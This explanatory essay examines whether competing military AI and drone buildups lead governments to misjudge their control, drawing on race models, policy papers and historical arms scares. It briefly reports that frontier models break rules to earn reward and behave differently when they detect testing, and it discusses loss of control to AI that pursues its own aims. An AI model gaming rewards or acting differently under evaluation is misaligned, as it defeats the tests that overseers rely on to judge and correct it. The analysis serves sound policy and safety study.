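# Could Competing Military AI and Drone Buildups Lead Governments to Misjudge Their Control over AI?

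## The claim and the terms it depends on

Military artificial intelligence includes software that helps soldiers find targets and plan operations, and weapons that carry out part of an attack without a human operator. Several states are buying such systems quickly, partly because their rivals are. Some people worry that this competition will leave governments with forces they control less well than they think. This worry predates the current systems, and Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, wrote in *Technology Roulette* (2018) about loss of control in the pursuit of military superiority.

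The Pentagon is gathering its scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to reach initial operating capability by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). China is expanding its drone and AI forces. Ukraine and Russia already fight with very large numbers of drones and are developing software to coordinate them.

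It is hard to establish whether any of these governments controls the systems it is fielding, because control can't be measured directly. Tests on a range can show how often a drone hits a marked vehicle in clear weather. They provide much less evidence of whether a commander could call off two hundred drones under jamming, against an enemy who has studied them. American policy does require a weapon to have shown its performance "under realistic conditions", in the words of the Department of War, the Pentagon's current name for itself. But in June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave officials 120 days to develop standard methods for testing national-security AI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, so common methods were evidently still missing that summer. Leaders therefore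 act on a belief about control, based on trials, contractors' briefings and the fact that nothing has gone badly wrong so far.

### What control consists of

Control here means the ability of responsible people to predict what a system will do, direct it, and stop or correct it in time. An air-defence officer has control over a missile battery if she knows which radar tracks it will treat as hostile, can change those settings, and can cancel a launch before the missile leaves. Leaders misjudge their control when the control they believe they have differs from what they would have when it mattered. For example, they might believe the officer has ten seconds to cancel a launch when she would have only two in a mass attack.

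Most writing on AI and "loss of control" never defines the thing lost. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, try to repair this. To be in control, on their account, is to be able to set plausibly attainable goals that are not foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. That takes four things:

- the ability to set goals and to change them when circumstances change;
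- a working control loop, in which the organisation senses its surroundings, decides, intervenes, and senses again;
- "requisite variety", a term from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby for enough capacity to answer whatever the environment throws up (a missile defence that can stop any one missile may fail against a thousand at once);
- parts whose own goals fit the goals of the whole.

Chin and colleagues distinguish the variety a system has on paper from the variety it will exercise in operation. This distinction is probably the most useful part of the framework for armed forces. An abort switch that works in testing adds no variety in battle if no operator has the authority or time to press it.

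They also write control as a function *f(g, s)* of a goal *g* and the system *s* chosen to reach it, which equals yes when the goal is attainable and the system has a high chance of attaining it. A leader misjudges control by believing the value is yes when it is no. The notation is crude, since control comes in degrees, but it ties control to a particular goal. With the same drones and crews, an air force might have control for the goal "destroy the radar" but not for "destroy the radar without starting a wider war". A state can also lose control of a drone while still controlling the campaign.

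American official language is narrower. NSPM-11 treats controllability as the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Monitoring outcomes is little help once a missile is in the air. But the memorandum lists reliability and steerability separately, so it doesn't leave out prediction entirely.

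Chin and colleagues think AI itself can widen the gap between belief and fact, because access to AI tools may persuade an organisation that it has more capacity, or a better control loop, than it has. Their evidence is civilian and fairly thin. One example is an AMD director's complaint that a coding model had become far worse after an update, which shows dependence on a tool more than a false belief about it. The payments company Klarna is a better example. Its AI assistant answered routine customer queries in under two minutes, and managers took that as a gain across the whole service and slowed hiring. Quality then fell badly in the unusual cases, and Klarna reversed course. Klarna could learn of the problem from daily customer complaints, but an army that makes the same mistake with targeting software may get no comparable signal until a war.

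### Weapons, software and supervisors

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The term covers a munition that circles an area, detects a radar's emissions and dives on it, but not a drone that a pilot steers to its target by video link. The definition follows Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. States have not agreed on an international definition, and the American categories depend on the operator's role rather than the sophistication of the machine, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains.

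Disputes about how many such weapons exist are therefore partly disputes about definitions. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, holds that it would be hard to point to a fully autonomous weapon in successful use, while Chin and colleagues cite reports of autonomous weapons in Libya and Ukraine. A CSIS paper first states that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy at the level of the individual drone, with Russia closest, but later states that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". These conflicting accounts are a poor basis for a leader's beliefs about control.

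CSIS argues more convincingly that the definition should cover the software that selects targets and assigns drones to them. If software chooses the target and a separate drone delivers the explosive, a definition that covers only the drone leaves out the software that made the choice. A minister could then truthfully say that the army has no autonomous weapons while mistakenly believing that people choose the targets.

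A missile battery with a human *in* the loop fires only if a person approves each engagement, while one with a human *on* the loop fires unless someone intervenes. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 US directive did not require a human in the loop and never used the phrase, although many people assume that American policy has this requirement. Under the 2023 version, weapons should be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Two officials can both endorse that phrase while picturing very different amounts of supervision. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, warns that people routinely treat semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons as the same thing, and that this can cause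 dangerous oversights in deployment.

A decision-support system proposes targets, assessments or plans and leaves the formal decision to a person. The main American example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which began as intelligence and targeting software. A looser example is ChatGPT, which a US major general consulted on leadership decisions affecting thousands of soldiers, according to Chin and colleagues. Time pressure and complexity may make human oversight "more formal than meaningful", in the words of *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries. If an officer has four seconds to review each recommendation, the system formally has a human in the loop but works much like one that acts unless someone stops it.

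Alignment is how far an AI system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. If trainers reward a surveillance model for every truck it reports, it may learn to report haystacks as trucks. More generally, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that training rewards are a proxy for what people want, and that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn them.

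In international relations, a security dilemma arises when one state's defensive preparations look threatening to another, which arms in response. Chin and colleagues offer a hypothetical case in which an AI system monitoring a tense border makes too many errors. The government feels it has lost control of the border and sends battle-ready troops while engineers repair the system. The neighbouring state reads the troops as preparation for an attack. The leaders' overreaction to losing control has turned a fixable technical fault into a military crisis.

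### Three kinds of failure

People use "losing control of military AI" for at least three different things, and evidence about one often tells us little about the others.

A drone may hit the wrong target. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, the 2012 directive listed causes including human error, malfunctions, software mistakes, degraded communications and enemy cyberattack. A close civilian parallel is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Chin and colleagues report that its software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly. Such failures are usually local and leave wreckage to examine, and testers can estimate how often they occur, given enough time.

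Two automated forces may escalate faster than their commanders can act, even when every component works as designed. Chin and colleagues mention two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs responded to each other until one book cost more than $23 million. Each seller could have tested its own program thoroughly without finding the problem, because it arose from the interaction between the two programs. Armed forces face a harder problem because the other system belongs to an adversary who keeps it secret.

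Finally, a capable AI may pursue aims its operators did not set. This danger concerns Rendall and colleagues most. They fear that a race between the United States and China towards AI far beyond human ability could cause humanity to lose control of its own future. They cite cases of current systems knowingly breaking rules in pursuit of reward, and note that frontier models can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adjust their behaviour, which weakens the tests from which leaders form their beliefs about control. Rendall and colleagues accept that the likelihood of an AI pursuing its own aims in this way remains in dispute. Recognition errors, such as a drone mistaking a tractor for a tank, are not evidence for or against it.

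### From rivalry to misjudgement

For competition to produce misjudged control, four things have to happen in sequence.

Step 1 is that rivalry leads governments to demand less proof before they field a system. The mechanism is a trade-off, because rules that keep a system under control also restrict what it can do. *Meaningful Human Command* calls it seemingly paradoxical to pursue autonomous systems and then limit them to meet requirements for human control. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that where safety means less capability or speed, war pushes buyers towards the less safe product. Shortened trials or waived reviews that officials justify by pointing to a rival would support this step, while programmes that miss deadlines to finish testing even as the rival fields its version would count against it. Some such delays are likely, because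 soldiers have to stand near these weapons and armies therefore also want them to be predictable. Kempkey and colleagues treat that preference as one of the main uncertainties.

Step 2 is that decisions move to machines. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will "inevitably" conclude that AI should replace human operators. "Inevitably" is too strong, but militaries do have an incentive to replace operators, since CSIS counts three to six people behind a single drone strike in Ukraine. The step is happening if human approvals per strike fall and each operator supervises more drones, but not if AI gives better advice to staff who go on making the same decisions. Kempkey and colleagues allow that the danger could even reverse where AI augments people and oversight stays effective.

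Step 3 is that human supervisors catch fewer errors than planners assume. The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should prompt doubt. Researchers can test this step fairly directly by planting errors, counting how many the supervisors stop at operational speed, and comparing the result with the plan's assumption. If supervisors miss three errors in ten, the step is confirmed when the plan assumed they would miss one, but refuted when it assumed three. Better monitoring software could also help people catch more errors, a possibility the more pessimistic papers tend to omit.

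Step 4 is that leaders do not learn of the gap. Even when people inside an organisation know of a danger, the organisation may not act on it. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had correctly identified the danger that cold posed to its rubber seals, but NASA managers under schedule pressure launched anyway. Success can also mislead leaders. Rendall and colleagues compare the complacency that might follow apparently successful alignment with the confidence in deterrence that has grown over decades without nuclear war. Test failures that contractors do not pass on would support this step, as would public assurances that contradict internal results. Independent testers with direct access to ministers would count against it, especially if ministers then restrict or withdraw systems. An absence of reported failures is very weak evidence, since the system may be safe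 or its failures may be going unreported.

Governments can lower their standards and delegate more to AI without misjudging their control over it. Suppose a minister is told that one drone strike in twenty will hit the wrong target, and she fields the drones anyway because losing the war would be worse. She may be wrong to accept that risk, but she knows what it is. If she had believed the rate was one in two hundred, she would have misjudged her control. The two cases look the same from outside, with the same drones, errors and speeches, but only the second supports the claim. A Pentagon memorandum of January 2026 that ranks moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment is, on its face, evidence that a government has knowingly accepted a risk.

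The evidence has to cover what leaders believed as well as what their systems did, and secrecy hides both. It also has to show that rivalry contributed to any misjudgement. Organisations overrate their machines even without a military rival, as Klarna did, and if unhurried military programmes show the same gap between belief and performance as hurried ones, the race did not cause it. Kempkey and colleagues decline to put numbers on a similar chain from conflict to loss of control because they consider the links too speculative and any figure falsely precise. That seems right for a capable AI with aims of its own, but it is probably too pessimistic for drones that hit the wrong target, since testers can count those errors and compare them with what ministers expected.

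## What models of an arms race predict, and whether this is one

Economists and political scientists have studied step 1, in which rivalry leads governments to demand less proof, by modelling a race as a game. Each player chooses how fast to go, greater speed raises the chance of a disaster, and the modeller works out what rational players would do. These models can show which features of a rivalry would push self-interested players to cut back on safety, and which assumptions that result depends on, but they can't establish how likely a disaster is.

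### The basic race

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. The model also applies to other technologies where arriving first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success no better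 than a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader picks safety *s*, the follower can win only by dropping its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its project would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it stands aside, the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the follower gets *s*(1 − *e*). The follower is indifferent when

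*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* = Δ/*e*.

The leader raises its level of safety only to the point beyond which the follower would do better to cut corners and overtake. Safety can't exceed 1, so a leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity takes every precaution.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the enmity falls to 0.5, safety doubles to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If the leader in this friendlier race tried for a safety of 0.8, the follower could win with a safety just under 0.5, for a payoff of about 0.5. Standing aside would give the follower only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it would overtake the leader. In equilibrium the follower never wins, but the leader still cuts safety because the follower is close enough to overtake it.

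Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what they know. They drew capabilities at random between 0 and a ceiling µ, where a higher µ means that skill matters more than corner-cutting. For an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
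| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether a small cut in safety would win it. If two teams know they are level, each can see that a small cut would be enough. Adding teams usually increases the danger too. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

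The model assumes a single race with one prize and a disaster that harms everyone equally. But an army that fields a poor drone loses some drones, and perhaps some soldiers, and can try again. Safety and performance also overlap more in weapons than the formula *c* − *s* allows, since a drone that attacks its own side's trench is both unsafe and useless. The model therefore fits a race towards very capable AI, or towards automated forces that could start a war, better than it fits recognition errors.

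A bigger limitation for the question of misjudged control is that the model assumes players know their own safety level. A leader with a safety level of 0.3 knows it is taking a 70% chance of disaster, like the minister who knowingly accepts one bad strike in twenty. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertainty about safety levels as a possible refinement but don't include it. Their result supports step 1 but isn't evidence that anyone misjudges their control.

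### How a race can favour optimists

Players can misjudge their own safety once they have to estimate it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen think it is a bad idea, but the one that thinks it is a good idea releases them. Even if every country estimated honestly, the most optimistic one decides the outcome.

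In the mathematical version, each agent estimates the action's value with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single agent wrongly acts about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one wrongly acts is about 50%.

The same reasoning applies to estimates of control. Suppose several states have equally controllable drone swarms, and the state with the highest estimate of its control fields its swarm first. Suppose also that each state's estimate is right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of σ. According to figures from the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019), the highest of two such estimates is too high by 0.56σ on average, and the highest of five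 by 1.16σ. If operators can actually call off 70% of attacks in time and σ is 10 percentage points, the first state to field its swarm will believe, on average, that the figure is about 76% when there are two states and about 82% when there are five. The first state therefore tends to overestimate its control even if its testers are unbiased and nobody hides their results from the government.

Hurried testing makes the error larger. If a state estimates that 70% from 100 independent trials, σ is about 4.6 points, and the most optimistic of five states overestimates by about 5 points. With 25 trials, σ doubles and the overestimate grows to about 11 points. Rivalry that shortens testing (step 1) can therefore lead states to overestimate their control, as well as to accept risks knowingly.

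This depends heavily on the errors being independent. If every state tests its drones in clear weather without jamming, every state will overrate them for the same reason. When errors are fully shared, all the estimates are equally wrong, and picking the highest adds no further error. When they are partly shared, with a correlation of 0.75 between any two states, the extra overestimate is half as large as it would be with independent errors. But a shared error, which the formula does not measure, can be far larger than the one that selection adds. It could leave all five states 30 points too confident. Armed forces probably share many errors, since no state has much experience of large autonomous forces fighting each other.

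The states also have to be similar. In Smith and Winkler's example with three options, the expected overestimate falls from 0.85σ to 0.22σ once the true values are one σ apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then usually the best one. The most optimistic state also may not be the first to field a system. A country losing a war may field one it thinks is poorly controlled because it has nothing better. Bostrom and colleagues assume agents who all want the common good and disagree only about the facts, which does not describe two hostile general staffs.

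The effect can also occur without a foreign rival. A ministry that tests ten equally good prototypes and buys the one with the best score should expect to overrate it by 1.54 standard deviations of the test error, even in an unhurried peacetime programme. An arms race contributes to the effect only if it increases the errors or brings in more competitors.

Sensible bidders at an auction correct for this by bidding below their own estimate, because winning suggests that they have overestimated. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under their assumptions, agents should act only if the estimated value exceeds about 0.54 standard deviations when there are two agents, and 1 when there are four. A defence ministry could likewise demand better results when it learns that others have examined a similar weapon and held back. But rivals seldom announce such decisions, and a ministry may assume that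 they held back because they couldn't build the weapon.

### What changes in later models

Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous has not held up as a general rule. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to adopt a dangerous military technology. In their model, states compete less if they learn that their capabilities are far apart, and harder if they learn that they are close. Public information about capabilities is less risky than private information except in highly decisive races, where a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. Most drone competition is probably not that decisive, since rivals tend to develop countermeasures to each other's improvements, but a race to superintelligence might be.

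Safety research can also either lower or raise the total risk. Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a developer who needs fewer resources to make a system safe may put some of what it saves into speed. A more reliable abort link, for instance, makes a swarm of fifty drones safer, but it may lead a commander to launch five hundred. Whether the total risk falls depends on how many more drones the commander launches as a result.

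The leader sets the pace in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but a state that has fallen behind can be more dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard with only moderate hostility or limited ability avoids a risky technology unless it catches up, but a capable laggard facing a bitter rival may take the risk while still behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support. Participants in a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. Their attitudes to risk alone didn't explain these choices. However, the participants were playing a game and had no troops at risk.

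Newer models let players adjust over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance their capabilities while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both face a shared risk of disaster, which grows with that firm's distance above it. The firms race forever if the risk is low, but perpetual racing is not an equilibrium if the risk is high. In between, racing and restraint are both possible, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

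Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can speed up without provoking an immediate response. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar result. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops, and if neither can observe the other properly, both keep going in the hope that the other will give up first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and cannot reward restraint, which is probably why transparency looks so much worse there.

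These later games also suggest that misjudged control could cause a race, the reverse of the order in the four steps. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the players know the risk. If two governments instead believed the risk was low when it was high, they could keep racing even though accurate beliefs would have led them to slow down.

### Whether racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that states should not want to win a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They reason that racing makes sense only if the winner gains a decisive military advantage, but an advantage that large would give a losing nuclear power reason to attack before the race is over. An AI strong enough to provide it would also be strong enough to cause a catastrophe if its makers lost control, and a government in sole command of it could overwhelm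 the institutions that check its power at home. They conclude that the superpowers face a problem of trust, because each would prefer restraint if it could be confident that the other would hold back too.

Rendall and colleagues develop the argument further by looking more closely at how a war might start. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they can't easily count AI capability, so two rivals might each expect to win. A state might also fear that its rival was about to find its submarines or disable its command network, and become quicker to shoot in a crisis even if that fear were wrong. Racing would also leave less time for safety research, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together.

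They also quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. In the basic model, an enmity close to 1 produces that tolerance. Some Cold War rhetoric implied an enmity above 1, which is what anyone who really would rather be dead than communist has. Armstrong and colleagues set that case aside.

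The self-defeat argument is persuasive for a technology that could decide everything at once. It is much weaker for drones and targeting software, where the gains are smaller and a state that fails can usually try again. The argument also restrains only leaders who believe the danger is real. Rendall and colleagues themselves expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and leaders who overrate their control would see little reason to stop.

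One reply from people who consider falling behind the greater danger is Leopold Aschenbrenner's. In 2024 essays that Rendall and colleagues discuss, he wanted the United States to build a large lead so that it could use part of it to work on safety when the technology became dangerous. In the formula Δ/*e*, a longer lead (Δ) does allow more safety, but sprinting for one may provoke the rival into sprinting too, which would leave the lead unchanged and raise enmity (*e*). Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would choose to use the lead for safety and that China would not strike first. They see little sign that Washington would make that choice, because the administration talks about dominance much more than alignment.

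Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, focuses more on the weapons of the next few years. He thinks an attack by 10,000 AI-enabled drones would be too fast for people to counter, so a country without automated defences would lose. He notes that an American plan from December 2025 aimed for 300,000 drones by 2027, which he puts at about a twentieth of Ukrainian production. He calls proposals for pauses and treaties "both unwise and unlikely to succeed", because states can hide software and training data, and inspectors would have ample opportunity to spy. Ferguson discloses that he invests in AI companies, but his point about verification is serious, and the models in which secrecy undermines restraint support it.

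Ferguson's argument leaves the question of control open, because a country may be right to field automated defences quickly and still misjudge how well its officers can supervise them. If he is correct about the speed of attack, officers will have little time to correct these defences, so a government has more need to know what the defences will do without supervision.

### Whether this is an arms race

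The models assume an arms race, but some specialists doubt that there is one. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applied the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two or more comparable rivals to increase military spending at abnormal rates at the same time because of pressure from each other, not for domestic reasons. Wallace put the historical average at 4 to 5% growth a year after inflation and considered more than 10% typical of an arms race. The United States spent about $5 billion on military AI research in fiscal 2020, roughly 0.7% of its defence budget, which Scharre considered far too small to qualify. He still rejected the idea of a spending race in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, where he put AI at around 1% of the budget and described a competition among armed forces to adopt the technology well.

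Newer budgets weaken his case but don't refute it. For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy, which it listed separately for the first time, out of a total of roughly $960 billion (about 1.4%). Spending would thus have grown from the $5 billion for 2020 by about 18% a year before adjusting for inflation, which is fast enough for an arms race. The comparison is rough, however, because the older figure covers AI research, while much of the newer one pays for drones and other uncrewed vehicles.

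Wallace's threshold applies to total military spending. In January 2026 President Trump called for a $1.5 trillion military budget for fiscal 2027, up from about $1 trillion. If fully funded, this would raise US military spending by far more than 10%. China's announced budget has been growing by about 7% a year, though official figures probably omit some spending. On these numbers, the United States may be starting to increase spending at an arms-race rate, but there is no clear evidence that both countries are doing so.

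Scharre himself stresses that small budgets don't prevent hasty fielding. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members in April 2000. Scharre points out that the Pentagon did not knowingly accept these deaths, because nobody knew the accident rate of an aircraft still in development. So the case shows misjudgement as well as lowered standards. But the programme manager blamed a funding deadline, which suggests that armed forces can skip tests without pressure from a foreign rival.

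AI makes this kind of ignorance more likely. Scharre cites a 2019 assessment by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found the Pentagon's testing methods "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Slow procurement offers little protection. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

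Scharre does think that states could end up in a race for speed. If one side's machines react faster, the other has to automate more to keep up, and eventually neither can supervise the fighting. This would be step 2 without any abnormal growth in spending. Stock exchanges have faced a similar problem with automated trading, but regulators there can halt the market when prices move too fast, and no regulator can halt a war. Even so, Scharre told Rodriguez that he expects the change to take decades, partly because senior American officers distrust automated decisions.

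In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of China racing America to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, agree that China doesn't yet appear to be racing for it. They add that Washington has also sometimes acted in ways that don't fit a race, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They attribute much of the rhetoric to technology companies that benefit from it, which is the kind of domestic cause Wallace's definition excludes. This is a strong objection to claims about a two-sided race for superintelligence, but it has little bearing on the competition in drones, of which Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to make between 8 and 15 million this year.

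A race that exists mainly in rhetoric can still reduce safety, because players act on what they believe about their rivals, as Americans did during the supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union. Suppose a government leads by 0.3 but its advisers convince it that the lead is only 0.1. At an enmity of 1, it would choose a safety level of 0.1 and accept a 90% chance of disaster. If it had known its real lead, it would have accepted a 70% chance. More testing of its own system would not correct the mistake, because the government already knows exactly how unsafe that system is and is wrong only about its rival.

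## Past arms races used as analogies

People who warn about a race in military AI cite several historical cases, including the supposed missile gap. Unlike the formal models, these cases involve real officials under pressure, and because archives have since opened, historians can compare what leaders believed with what was true. But people who cite these cases often confuse a government's misjudgment of its rival with misjudgment of its own weapons, and only the latter is misjudged control.

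### Danzig's case against equating superiority with security

Richard Danzig set out the general argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on AI risk, paid for it. Danzig accepts that the United States has good reason to want better military technology than its rivals, but denies that superiority makes it secure. Superiority protects a country mainly by deterring attack, and deterrence works only on an enemy who is deciding whether to attack, so it can't prevent a software fault or a misread radar track.

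Danzig also argues that pursuing superiority makes accidents more likely. New technologies are complex, and even their makers don't fully understand them. Rivals soon copy or steal them, and probably spend less on safety. As the systems multiply and spread to more owners, they interact in ways that nobody has tested. A virus that escapes from a rival's laboratory can also harm the country that pioneered the technique. Danzig therefore expects the American national security establishment to lose control of what it creates "on a number of occasions and in a number of ways".

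Danzig draws on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital systems. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), which combines an interview with him and examples from other sources, cites the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. American scientists expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, mainly because they had wrongly assumed one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute very little. The fallout contaminated more than 600 people. Alex Wellerstein, a historian quoted in Warrior Maven's *Those Who Witnessed Castle Bravo Looked Into Armageddon*, says that scientists and officers had assured politicians and the Marshall Islanders "that they had things under control".

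Castle Bravo is a clear case of misjudged control. Officials left islanders downwind because of what they expected the bomb to do, and its yield was two and a half times what they had predicted. The role of rivalry is harder to judge. The United States was hurrying because the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device the year before, but the error came from a gap in scientists' knowledge of nuclear physics, and they might have made it even without the rush.

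The aviation example is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. A minor sensor fault made the autopilot hand control back to the crew, and the pilot flying pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. All 228 people on board died. In the digital example, armed forces came to depend on computer networks before anyone had made them secure, and now can't do without them. In an earlier report, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Report Warns of Inherent Risks in Cyber Technology*, Danzig wanted Washington to discuss with Russia and China how insecure networks might undermine nuclear command. He concludes that designers have to build control in from the start, because adding it later is extremely expensive and may be impossible.

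Danzig considers keeping a human in the loop "of little and declining benefit". Breaking Defense explains why with the example of a missile-defence officer, who sees only what software has made of the radar data, not the incoming missile itself. If the software has misidentified an airliner, she will approve a launch against what her screen shows as a missile. This supports step 3, in which supervisors catch fewer errors than planners assume, but it is an argument about how the work is organised, with no measurement of how many errors supervisors miss.

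Because he expects failures, he recommends that armed forces plan for accidents as seriously as for attacks and have independent "red teams" look for weaknesses. They should also work with their opponents on accident reporting, shared controls and common contingency plans. He reproduces a checklist that Jason Matheny, then head of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, used before starting a programme. Its questions include how long a major rival would take to turn the technology into a weapon, whether the United States would regret having developed it if someone stole it, and how foreign intelligence services might misread the programme.

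Danzig's forecast is hard to dispute, partly because it covers accidents, unexpected interactions and sabotage, and every large military has some of those. But it doesn't establish that leaders hold false beliefs. Danzig says nobody can reliably estimate the risks, and a minister who agreed with him would know that her control was uncertain. Evidence of what leaders believed under pressure has to come from particular races.

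### The German bomb

Fear of a German atomic bomb was the main reason many scientists urged the United States to build one. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl describe this race in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). In June 1942, Hitler decided against a crash programme. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The Manhattan Project began in earnest that summer, and by 1944 it was consuming 0.4% of American GDP, even though Germany had dropped out of the race.

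Before the United States had an atomic bomb, it learned that it had overestimated Germany's progress toward one. In November 1944, an American intelligence team searching captured Strasbourg found papers that convinced its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory the following month, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August. By then the bomb project had other purposes, including ending the war with Japan and strengthening the American position against the Soviet Union.

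Belfield and Ruhl apply this to AI. They think American experts who believe they are in a race with China should first check whether the race exists. They accept, however, that the scientists of 1942 were right to act on what they knew. Others cite the Manhattan Project as a model. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence.

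Belfield and Ruhl want better intelligence about rivals, but events after Strasbourg suggest that this may not be enough. Accurate information about Germany arrived eight months before the first test, yet the programme continued. An AI programme justified by Chinese progress could similarly acquire contractors and military users who would want it to continue even if that progress proved slower than expected.

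The wartime record on control of the weapon itself is mixed. The physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it couldn't. They tested the plutonium design at full scale, but sent the uranium bomb to Hiroshima without a full test because its design was simpler and uranium was scarce. A crash on take-off could have set that bomb off, so William Parsons, the officer in charge of it, loaded its explosive charge during the flight. Skipping the test gives step 1 some support. But the people responsible understood these risks fairly well, so the Manhattan Project is mainly an example of misjudging a rival.

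### Bombers, missiles and battleships

Several famous scares left forecasts that historians can compare with later counts.

| What officials feared | Forecast | What the rival had |
|---|---|---|
| German dreadnoughts, including battlecruisers (British fear, 1909) | 17 by spring 1912 | 9 |
| Soviet heavy bombers (US fear, 1956) | 800 by 1960 | Fewer than 200 |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles (US fear, 1958) | 500 by 1961 or 1962 | A few dozen in 1962 |

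The Soviet Union encouraged the bomber scare. At an air show in July 1955, ten new Bison bombers flew past, circled out of sight and came back with eight more, so foreign observers counted 28. From 1956, photographs from American U-2 spy planes showed far fewer bombers at Soviet bases than the forecasts implied.

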